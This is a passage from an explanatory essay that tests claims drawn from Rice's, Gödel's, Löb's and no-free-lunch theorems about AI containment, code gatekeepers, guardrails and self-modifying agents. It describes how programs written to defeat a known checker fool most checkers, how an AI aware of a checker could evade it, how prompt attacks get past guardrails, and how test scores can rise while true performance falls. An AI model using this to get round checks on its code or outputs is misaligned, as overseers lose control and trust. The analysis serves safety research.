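CSER's stronger reply is that developers need not build an AI that executes arbitrary programs. Even an AI that can simulate any program need not act on the program's instructions. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a man could work through a program on paper and reach the line "harm humans" without harming anyone. The proof requires a system that performs the harmful operation whenever a simulated program reaches it, and the paper gives no reason why a superintelligence would have to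 do this.

The argument also fails the tolerance test. The paper's definition of containment requires the strategy to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A strategy that blocks every action it can't prove harmless meets the first requirement but not the second. So the unavoidable errors can all be harmless actions blocked rather than harmful ones allowed. The theorem doesn't establish how useful the AI would then be, which is a serious question.

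Manuel Alfonseca applied something like the overreach test himself. Yuan (2021), reporting for the AI news site Synced, quotes his view that human-level AI will be uncontrollable too, since one can ask whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It is not possible, but societies still function. A superintelligence might be much harder to restrain than a person, but that would be because of its intelligence. The proof does not depend on intelligence and applies equally to a ten-line script that runs whatever code it is given.

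CSER does not claim that advanced AI will be predictable in practice. Complex programs can have unintended consequences even if no theorem proves them unpredictable. The verified operating system is also limited evidence about neural networks, because people designed its code to be verified.

### Building from verified parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose a way to design AI systems for verification. They define an AI as aligned if a given judge would approve all its outputs, and they accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They suggest starting from a few provably aligned components and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many systems, each with a proof of alignment. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt.

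*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 preprint by Melo and colleagues, describes a filter that uses a judge, a program that takes an input and a proposed output and returns yes or no. The system runs its neural network, passes the output to the judge, and substitutes an approved stock answer if the judge returns no. Every output that leaves the system is therefore approved, whatever the network does. The network has to halt because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. An agent that calls a network repeatedly might run forever, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

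The filter works as they claim, without anyone having to understand the network. Its weak point, as they acknowledge, is the judge. A program can easily check that an output lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises all harmful advice.

However, the preprint overstates what halting achieves by claiming that if a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too. That also requires a limit on input length. For example, a program could take a number n, run some other program for n steps, and misbehave if the other program has stopped by then. It would halt on every input, but it would be safe on all of them only if the other program never stops. This objection does not affect the preprint's main example, because an ordinary network accepts inputs of a fixed size.

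### Systems that modify themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues, granting that one fixed, finite system can in principle be checked by going through every case. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide which statements hold for finite systems of every size. Developers usually want a guarantee about one system with a known amount of memory, so the theorem matters only if that system might later turn into any of the others. Gumbau Mezquita thinks it might, because an AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would rewrite its own code.

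The paper models self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its successor. Its central theorem is that, under certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof treats "keeps its safety status when updated" as a behavioural property and applies Rice's theorem to it. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can decide, for every system known to be safe now, whether it will be safe after its next update. The paper also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

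The first of these inferences fails in the paper's own example, where a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now can predict that the update will make it unsafe, without examining the program. It is undecidable whether the program was safe before the update.

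Other update rules do support the inference. Suppose a program is "safe" if it halts on input 0, and the updated program responds to every input as the old one responded to input 1. Predicting whether a safe program stays safe then requires predicting whether it halts on input 1, which no algorithm can do for every program. So the difficulty does arise for some kinds of self-modification, but the paper's hypotheses don't guarantee it.

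The filter proposed by Melo and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim about lasting certificates. If the system can modify its network but not the judge or the time limit, every output still has the judge's approval however often the network changes. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes avoids the theorem, but holds that the system is then no longer general. That conclusion is true only because the paper defines generality as unrestricted self-modification. People are the usual standard of general intelligence, and they can't rewrite their own brains at will.

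Melo and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about what is possible in principle. But their guarantee no longer holds if the system can alter the filter. Preventing this is a computer security problem, and a capable system might be good at defeating security.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up closer to current practice, in which an agent proposes a new version of itself and an automatic reviewer accepts or rejects it. A reviewer is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. The paper proves that no reviewer that always finishes can be both. The proof is a diagonal argument that constructs a new version which performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Moser and colleagues note that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem. They go further by showing that a reviewer can't even reliably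 find one improvement in a list of proposals that contains some. They also provide Lean versions of their main theorems.

Developers can tolerate an incomplete reviewer. One that rejects every doubtful update is sound, and missing an improvement is usually less serious than installing a harmful change. The paper's result about limited testing is more troubling in practice. A reviewer can recover its guarantees by running limited tests on a limited number of proposals, but the guarantees then apply only to the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises and true performance falls in every round. The construction shows that this is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens.

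### What a checker can confirm

The difference between rejecting a program when in doubt and deciding every case is central to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026). In the paper, a gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Each verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check.

When a rule forbids some operation, which the paper calls opening the safe, violations are easy to certify. The certificate is the number of steps after which the program opens the safe, and anybody can check it by running the program for that long. But no system of certificates can cover every program that obeys the rule without also covering some that break it. If one did, it could be applied to programs of the form "run T, and if T stops, open the safe", and a certificate of safety would prove that T never stops.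 Running T while searching for a certificate would then settle whether any given T stops, because eventually either T would stop or the search would find a certificate.

For two other kinds of rule, neither compliance nor violation can be certified in general. The first requires that a program's published output not depend on a secret. Two outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and an observer can't tell whether an output has ended or is only slow. The second requires that the program eventually answer every request. Answering one request doesn't show that it will answer the next, and an observer can't tell whether a long wait will ever end.

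Even a short, readable program can be hard to certify. One of Pérez-Acle's examples tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproved when the paper appeared, there is no such number. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. It passed tests of up to a million steps.

#### Time limits and conservative lists

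If programs may run for only a fixed number of steps, the gatekeeper can always reach a correct verdict by running each one for that long in a sandbox, isolated from everything outside. Pérez-Acle proves that even a checker that reads the code instead must, if it is always right, take nearly as long as the time limit on some programs, apart from a constant factor on standard models of a computer. The proof is another diagonal argument, in which a program can make the checker's verdict wrong if the verdict arrives with enough time left. Any much faster checker must therefore sometimes err or abstain.

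Abstention is often acceptable. A gatekeeper may have to admit certain programs and refuse forbidden ones, but be free to do either with the rest. It can then use a conservative list, which contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones, and whose membership can be checked reliably. The Linux operating system's checker for small programs called eBPF extensions works this way, admitting only those it can prove safe. Ethereum, a network for running financial contracts, instead caps the computation in each transaction.

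Conservative lists can exclude many permitted models. In an exhaustive study of small finite models, Pérez-Acle's simplest list for the safe-opening rule admitted 71.9% of the permitted models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. It admitted no forbidden models. Better lists would exclude fewer permitted models, so these figures reflect the crudeness of this method and not a limit on all methods.

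Rewording a rule can also help. "Never leaks data" has no general certificate, but "records its purpose in a log before it first writes a file" does, because a finite record of the run can permanently establish that the rule was met. The reworded rule may still not give enough protection.

#### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to measure how often short tests miss unsafe ones, with 200,000 programs at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these programs, 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4, but it missed 30.2% of those of length 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

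These figures leave out programs whose behaviour the study could not determine, and late violations are especially likely to be among them. Random strings of instructions are also unlike the code that people or language models write. Still, the experiment is good evidence that programs don't usually contain late violations by accident.

The results were very different when each program was written to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran the program for the full time was always right. The other seven were wrong at every limit about the programs written to defeat them. These seven included a checker that ran the program for half the time, one that searched its text for the forbidden instruction, and one that flipped a coin. The programs that defeated them were only a few hundred characters long.

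So the quantifier test depends on who writes the code. An ordinary coding agent has no reason to produce such programs, and short tests may catch most of its mistakes. An AI that knew how a checker worked and was trying to get past it could easily produce such programs. Even then, a gatekeeper that is free to refuse programs can reject any it can't clear.

### Fixed networks and agents

If the operator limits the length of a fixed network's input and output, the network always stops and has only finitely many possible inputs. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to such a system and cannot show that it is unverifiable.

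An agent that writes and runs programs is different, because Rice's theorem covers the programs it could write, if we ignore the memory limits of real computers. Agarwal (2026) makes the same distinction in *No Certificate for Alignment*. Deciding whether a system has an alignment property on every input is undecidable for architectures that can carry out any algorithm, and NP-hard for ordinary networks without loops. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Limiting how long an agent's programs can run makes questions about their behavior decidable again, but with the drawback that Pérez-Acle describes.

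### Finite does not mean feasible

A decidable problem can still be impossible to solve in practice. A 28-by-28 black-and-white image has 784 pixels, so there are 2^784 such images, or about 10^236, and no computer will ever test a network on all of them. Similarly, a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right about such machines must take roughly that many steps on some of them.

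Neural network verifiers try to avoid checking inputs one by one. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If a verifier fixes which units pass numbers on and which output zero, the network becomes linear, and the simplex method can handle it. But n units have up to 2^n such combinations. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, includes a proof that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method finds counterexamples efficiently in every case.

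This is a worst-case result, and Katz and colleagues presented it alongside a method that often does much better. Their algorithm, Reluplex, first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU conditions. The solution often shows that a unit can be in only one of its two states, and each unit settled this way halves the number of combinations. Reluplex then tries both states only for the units still in doubt. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that this made it possible to verify networks ten times larger than before. The main test was a family of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2 × 10^90 combinations.

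By 2025, other methods had verified narrow properties of image classifiers with millions of weights, such as that slight changes to a given picture would not alter its label. Progress has been uneven. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, still cites the small aircraft networks as a sign that the technique can work on real networks. Language models are far larger than these classifiers. GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020.

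The size test therefore gives pessimists a better argument than Rice's theorem does. Nobody can currently prove much about all the possible outputs of a large language model, although the problem is decidable. NP-completeness does not show that this will always be true, because it concerns the hardest networks, and trained ones may be easier to verify. Developers might also train networks to make verification easier. But a claim that verification will soon cover large language models needs evidence from much larger networks than researchers have handled so far.

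### What a safety proof is about

Another objection to verification would apply even if checking were instant. People care about what happens in the world, but a proof about a program covers only a mathematical description. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft networks would give the same advice after small changes to certain inputs. They didn't prove that the sensors are accurate, or that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. A proof could cover more if it included a description of the sensors and aircraft, but it would then depend on that description being accurate.

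The gap is wider for "harm". The containment proof includes an operation whose purpose is to harm people, and Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation in his paper is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Real software has no such instruction. An agent can do harm by sending an ordinary email, and whether it does depends on who reads the email and what they do next. A proof that an agent will never harm people would have to describe all this exactly, and no one knows how to do that.

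The objection is weaker when the property concerns only what happens inside the computer. A proof that a program never reads files outside its own folder relies on assumptions about the hardware and operating system, but engineers can examine those separately. If the program does read such a file, they know that one of the assumptions is false. Bridge-builders rely on models in much the same way. The objection shows that proofs can't replace testing and monitoring, but it gives no reason to do without proofs where the property is easy to state.

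### Morality, headlines and sales claims

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that machines that learn their principles from data can't be moral agents. Passamonti imagines a military drone that sees civilians gathering near its target. The drone has to decide whether to abort, and it will strike if it never decides. Passamonti argues that, by Turing's theorem, no separate machine could determine with certainty whether the drone will decide, and that an agent without this guarantee doesn't qualify as moral.

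The theorem shows only that no machine can predict for every possible program whether it will halt, and the drone runs one program. Its designers could also guarantee a decision by setting a time limit and making "abort" the default. The argument also fails the overreach test. Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always decide, but people sometimes freeze, and nobody can prove in advance that a given person won't. These objections don't show that machines can be moral, because that depends on questions the halting problem doesn't address.

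In autumn 2026 some news sites presented these old theorems as a new setback for AI. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026) says they refute the technological singularity because machines will never be able to solve every problem. But a machine could far surpass people without solving every problem. A month later another Ukrainian site ran *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). It credits a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, but the only theorem it names is Rice's, which Rice published in that journal in 1953.

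Rice's theorem is useful for judging companies' claims about their products. If a vendor claims that its scanner accepts any program, always gives a verdict on whether the program will behave safely, and is never wrong, a buyer can know the claim is false without testing the product. The buyer can then ask which programs the scanner covers, what exactly it checks, and how often it refuses to give a verdict. A vendor who promises only that no approved program will ever write outside its own folder may be telling the truth, if the scanner also rejects some harmless programs.

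## Gödel's incompleteness theorems and claims about guardrails, trust and self-improvement

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of proof. Writers have used them to argue that machines can never equal the human mind, that no filter can reliably stop a chatbot from helping criminals, that an AI system can't be both trustworthy and as capable as a person, and that an AI that rewrites itself can't trust its next version.

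### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of a language, some axioms, and rules for deriving theorems from the axioms. Gödel's theorems apply to a formal system F if it meets three conditions. F must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. A computer must be able to check whether something is an axiom and whether a proof follows the rules. F must also contain a certain amount of arithmetic. The first theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that F's language contains statements that F can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that F cannot prove that it is consistent.

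Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be about proofs. This allowed him to construct a diagonal argument:

1. Write a statement G that amounts to "F has no proof of G".
2. Suppose that F proves G. F can verify that proof by calculation, so F also proves that a proof of G exists. This contradicts G, so F is inconsistent.
3. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G. Since this is exactly what G states, G is true.
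4. This reasoning is elementary enough for F to carry out, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which step 3 rules out.

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser adjusted G so that a consistent F can't disprove it either.

The theorems need all three conditions. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms. A system that takes every truth of arithmetic as an axiom is also complete, but no program can decide which statements are its axioms. An inconsistent system proves every statement under the usual rules of logic. Even when the theorems apply, G is unprovable in F but not in every system. Adding the axiom "F is consistent" to F gives a system that proves G, though the new system has an unprovable statement of its own.

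### Why a network's outputs are not theorems

A language model has no axioms or rules of inference, and it may answer "yes" to a question on one occasion and "no" on another. If its outputs counted as theorems, the system would be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorems apply only to consistent systems. It would also differ from other inconsistent systems, which can prove every statement from a single contradiction. A model that contradicts itself about the date of a battle can still multiply correctly.

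A computer runs the network by exact rules, but those rules don't make the network's text true or consistent, because a program can follow exact rules and still print false statements. This answers the objection, which some people raise, that the network must be a formal system because it runs by exact rules. The rules do make it possible to prove facts about the network, such as which token is most probable after a given text.

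Gödel's theorems apply to a model's work if the model writes proofs for a checker such as Lean. They limit what both people and machines can prove from Lean's axioms. Either can propose new axioms, as mathematicians sometimes do.

### The argument that minds surpass machines

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the first theorem shows the mind is not a computer. Suppose somebody claims that a machine equals Lucas's mind. The statements the machine can prove form a formal system, which has an unprovable statement G. Lucas can see that G is true by following the proof above, so he can do something the machine can't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas is right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a person.

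The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a version that starts from a thinker's knowledge of his own mind. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it. Suppose a formal system F captures all of Penrose's reasoning. Penrose knows his reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that he is F. He therefore knows that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove this statement, even though it should be able to prove everything he can work out on the assumption that he is F. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no formal system captures all of his reasoning.

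The standard reply is that people don't know that their own reasoning is sound. Gödel's proof establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To get further than F, a person has to know that F is consistent. This may be possible for a short list of familiar axioms, but nobody could tell by inspection whether a system complicated enough to describe a human mind is consistent. Experts have been wrong even about short lists. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from what he took to be basic laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

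If a person were equivalent to a consistent formal system, the second theorem implies that the person could not prove that system's consistency, and people can't. The observation Lucas relies on is therefore what we would expect whether or not minds are machines. Gödel himself did not think that his theorems alone showed that minds are not machines. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley applied the argument to Lucas himself, using a statement which says that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everybody else can assert it without trouble, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

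### The argument that no guardrails are robust

Guardrails are the filters, rules and monitoring that operators use to block unacceptable requests to an AI system. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues from Gödel's theorem that, for any policy and any system design, some prompts will evade the policy and extract harmful information. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, revised the paper in April 2026.

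The theorem is about a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. For any such checker, there is a true statement for which it accepts no proof. Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which is about the lengths of programs:

1. Choose a number n. For a prompt x that the policy blocks, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
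2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen a blocked one with harmless words. So the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through longer and longer blocked prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x. The program then outputs that x.
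4. This program is short. Only the number n inside it grows as n grows, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. A million, for example, takes 20 bits. For large n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever output an x, a program shorter than n bits would have produced x, and the statement that the checker accepted would be false. So the checker never accepts a proof of any statement of this kind, although infinitely many of them are true.

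This shows that the checker can't confirm that certain prompts lack a short description. A string lacks a short description if it has no pattern that a program could exploit. The record of a long series of coin tosses is a typical example. Whether a prompt x has such a pattern is a different question from whether it asks for something forbidden, so the argument fails the meaning test. Before the proof, Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt that the policy deems unacceptable" as an example of a truth to check. That statement would be relevant, but the proof doesn't show that it is ever unprovable.

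Every x in the proof is a prompt that the policy already blocks. The program in step 3 has to recognise these prompts to go through them, so the proof assumes a working filter. The simplest counterexample to Vassilev's conclusion is a filter that blocks everything, since no prompt gets past it. This filter satisfies the hypotheses, and the theorem is true of it, because some of the blocked prompts have no short description and the checker can't confirm this. A help desk that accepts only fifty listed questions is a more useful example.

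The argument fails the overreach test too. With even numbers in place of the blocked prompts, the same proof shows that for infinitely many even numbers, the checker will accept no proof that the number lacks a short description. But the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is even, so the proof doesn't show that some even numbers will evade any test for evenness.

Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, whose context windows are finite. The proof has two cases. In one, programs of up to n bits can produce every blocked prompt, so the statement about length is false for all of these prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker won't accept the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm, and this one is false. The other case repeats the argument about program length and has the same gap.

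Vassilev cites a public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, which is a much better reason to doubt current guardrails than the theorem. Mattsson and colleagues describe another problem. An attacker can copy an honest user's question, so it is hard for a guardrail to stop attacks while letting every legitimate request through. Vassilev's advice to keep looking for new adversarial prompts and update the policy to cover them is sensible and doesn't depend on the proof.

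### A program that asks the system about itself

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's ideas more carefully. It considers systems that may answer a question or abstain, and proves that no such system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. A group of people trusts a system if they assume it is accurate. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving any problem that a person can provably solve.

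The proof uses a program much like P in Strachey's proof. The program runs forever if the system, A, predicts that it will stop, and stops at once if A gives any other response, including "don't know". An accurate A can't predict that the program will stop, so the program does stop. This reasoning gives anyone who assumes that A is accurate a short proof that the program stops. A can never give that answer, so it lacks human-level reasoning as Panigrahy and Sharan define it.

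This simple version works only if A always responds and uses no randomness. In the full proof, the new program receives a record of a supposed run of A, rather than running A itself, and checks that A could have taken each step. If the record is valid and ends in a favourable verdict on some program, the new program runs that program and alters its output. A favourable verdict on the new program would then require the new program's output to differ from itself, which is impossible. The proof also covers systems whose answers involve randomness, because even a tiny chance of a favourable verdict means a valid record of one exists.

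Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through networks, and deciding whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state. In a version with a time limit, A, like Pérez-Acle's checkers, needs almost all the permitted time to settle a question that a person can settle with a short proof. Training a new system to handle A's hard case only produces a system with a hard case of its own, as patching a halting checker does.

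The result also holds under a looser standard of accuracy. Suppose that A always finishes, and that if it ever answers "halts" about a randomised program, the frequency of that answer is within 25 percentage points of the program's true chance of halting. Suppose the same is true of "does not halt" and the chance of not halting. Then there is still a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time but on which A always abstains. However, A has to stay within this margin on every program it answers about, so the theorem doesn't cover a system that is right about nearly all programs and badly wrong about a few strange ones.

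#### A person in the system's place

The person in this proof has an advantage because the program's answer doesn't depend on the person's, not because the person reasons better. Suppose that Alice may answer a question with "yes", "no" or "pass" and never answers falsely. Somebody asks her, "Will your answer be something other than yes?" "Yes" would be false, and so would "no", because "no" is something other than "yes". So she has to pass, which makes "yes" the correct answer. Bob, who trusts Alice, can work this out and say so.

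By the theorem's standard, Alice doesn't reason at a human level, because Bob can solve a problem that she can't. Bob would fail in the same way if the question were about him. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also prove that A's program stops. The theorem therefore shows a difference between A and everyone else, including other AI systems, rather than between machines and people. Alice could be put in A's position even though her brain, unlike A's code, can't be part of a program, because a program could send her a message and wait for her reply.

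Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their result from that of Lucas and Penrose. Their main improvement is to state the assumption of accuracy openly, though this assumption also limits what the person knows. Their definition allows people to trust a system because of tests or by mistake, and a proof that starts from mistaken trust may reach a false conclusion.

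#### From "safety" to "accuracy"

The first version of the preprint *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) had the same proof but called accuracy "safety" and human-level reasoning "AGI". A reader could easily have concluded that mathematicians had proved safe, trusted AGI impossible. In the 2026 wording, the theorem is that a system that never answers falsely must abstain on some questions that the people who trust it can answer.

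The new name is better because accuracy is different from safety. Correct instructions for making a poison may be unsafe, while sometimes misidentifying birds is fairly harmless. A system that abstains on a question about itself also rarely causes danger by doing so. The theorem would matter for safety if a system had to answer such questions to do its job. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that programs that query a general-purpose system about themselves may become less far-fetched.

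### Löb's theorem and successors

An AI that designs its own replacement has a different problem with self-reference. It has to judge a system that reasons as it does, without working through all that system's reasoning in advance. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines trust for this situation. One formal system trusts another about a statement S if it proves "if the other system proves S, then S is true". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system trusts itself about S only if it can already prove S.

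The proof uses a statement that refers to itself:

1. Suppose that F proves "if F proves S, then S". Write a statement L that amounts to "if F proves L, then S".
2. If F proves L, F can also verify that it does, and putting these together gives S. F can carry out this reasoning itself, so F proves "if F proves L, then F proves S".
3. Combining this with the supposition in step 1, F proves "if F proves L, then S". This is L.
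4. F has now proved L and can verify that it has, so F proves S.

The second incompleteness theorem is the special case where S is "0 = 1". To trust itself about this S, a system must prove that it will never prove a contradiction, and only an inconsistent system can do this.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied Löb's theorem to agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in F that the action is acceptable, and it is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same F. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be acceptable. The natural way is to prove, for every action the successor might take, that if F proves the action is acceptable, then it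 is. By Löb's theorem, F would then prove that all those actions are acceptable, including the disastrous ones. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if F can prove that the weaker system is sound. But that successor would need an even weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Limits on time and memory don't remove the difficulty on their own, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to reasoners that can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

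The obstacle arises only if the agent must approve all the successor's decisions in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that it disappears if the successor is not allowed to act and only helps to prove theorems. The original agent can then check each proof as it arrives, without having to trust the successor in general. The equivalent for a machine that modifies itself is to restrict which parts of its code it may rewrite, but the protected parts then never improve.

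### Trust without proof

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a detailed example. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a mathematical language and revises the probabilities day by day as a slow process proves theorems. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It simulates a market of traders and sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner whose prices meet this standard is called a logical inductor.

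Because the algorithm assigns probabilities, it can handle statements that a system limited to yes or no could not answer correctly. One example is "on day n, the algorithm will give this statement a probability below 80%". If the probability were clearly below 80%, the statement would be true, so traders would buy tickets and push the price up. If it were clearly above 80%, the statement would be false, and traders would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 80% as n increases, and gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80% it will fall on.

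"Logical Induction" also proves a form of self-trust. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, a logical inductor now considers the statement at least about 95% likely. The rule has to be approximate. Take the statement "tomorrow's probability for this statement will be below 50%". If tomorrow's probability is 50% or more, the statement is false, so on that supposition the inductor should consider it false today, even though an exact rule would require a probability of at least 50%. The theorem allows for this by making the condition take effect gradually around the threshold.

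If a logical inductor's axioms are consistent, it assigns a probability approaching 1 to the claim that no proof up to a given length produces a contradiction, even when that length grows very fast. But the probability it assigns to the axioms being consistent with no limit on proof length stays strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't get around Gödel's second theorem by becoming certain that its axioms are consistent. The limited confidence is enough for most purposes, since people can only ever check finitely many proofs.

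Logical induction shows that the Löbian obstacle does not limit all reasoning, but it is much less useful as a design. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and many of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, so it does not directly determine whether an agent should build a particular successor.

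Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, took up that question for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. They count an agent as trusting its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self. In one of their results, an agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at the start. For every plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If reward depends only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

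As Demski and colleagues admit, this agent hardly needs trust, because it has already decided everything its later self will do. Their more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate its choices. For example, it might choose between a green and a red button twice, getting $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now and miss the larger prize. Their result for this agent assumes that such traps don't arise, which they consider too strong an assumption. They describe the results as sketches and the field as far from offering practical advice.

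### What the obstacle means for trained systems

The Löbian obstacle does not show that trained systems can't build reliable successors, because these systems do not act only on proofs in a fixed formal system. A company that uses one model to help train the next uses tests to decide whether to release the new model, and tests give evidence but not proof. Relying on tests doesn't make the company's trust justified. Neural networks don't meet the standard for a logical inductor, so the theorems about probabilistic self-trust offer no guarantee about them.

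The theorem is a stronger objection to idealised models of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form statements about their own beliefs. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The logics assume, among other things, that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Language models and people routinely fail to meet this condition. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid the contradiction.

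The obstacle matters most to a designer who wants a mathematical guarantee that lasts through unlimited self-modification. Some researchers have argued that such a guarantee is necessary. If each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an AI's goals, a billion modifications would produce about a thousand corruptions, while the conclusion of a valid proof doesn't become less certain with repetition. This is a good argument against relying on confidence short of proof for a billion unsupervised steps. It is weaker if people can inspect the system and correct errors along the way, or if there are only a few dozen steps. A proof would also rest on assumptions about the hardware and the goals, and errors in those could build up too.

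## No free lunch theorems and claims about general intelligence and learning human values

AI systems get most of their abilities by learning from examples. The no free lunch theorems limit what any learner can infer from examples, but they don't rule out general intelligence or a system that learns to behave safely in every situation. This is because the theorems give equal weight to every possible pattern of data, and real data are much more orderly. A less famous theorem limits what can be inferred about people's values from their behaviour, and that limit is harder to avoid.

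### Wolpert's theorem with three-bit inputs

A learning method takes labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling new inputs. The correct rule is called the target function. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that every method has the same average error on inputs that were not among the examples, if each guess counts as either right or wrong and the average gives all possible target functions equal weight.

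Suppose that each input is a string of three bits and each label is 0 or 1. There are eight inputs, so 2^8, or 256, target functions are possible. A learner sees that 000, 001 and 010 have the label 0, and that 100 and 101 have the label 1. So far the label has always matched the first bit, and most people would expect this to continue. The unseen inputs, 011, 110 and 111, can be labeled in eight ways, all consistent with the examples. The table compares a learner that expects the pattern to continue (0, 1, 1) with one that guesses the opposite (1, 0, 0).

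| True labels of 011, 110, 111 | Correct guesses, same as first bit | Correct guesses, opposite of first bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
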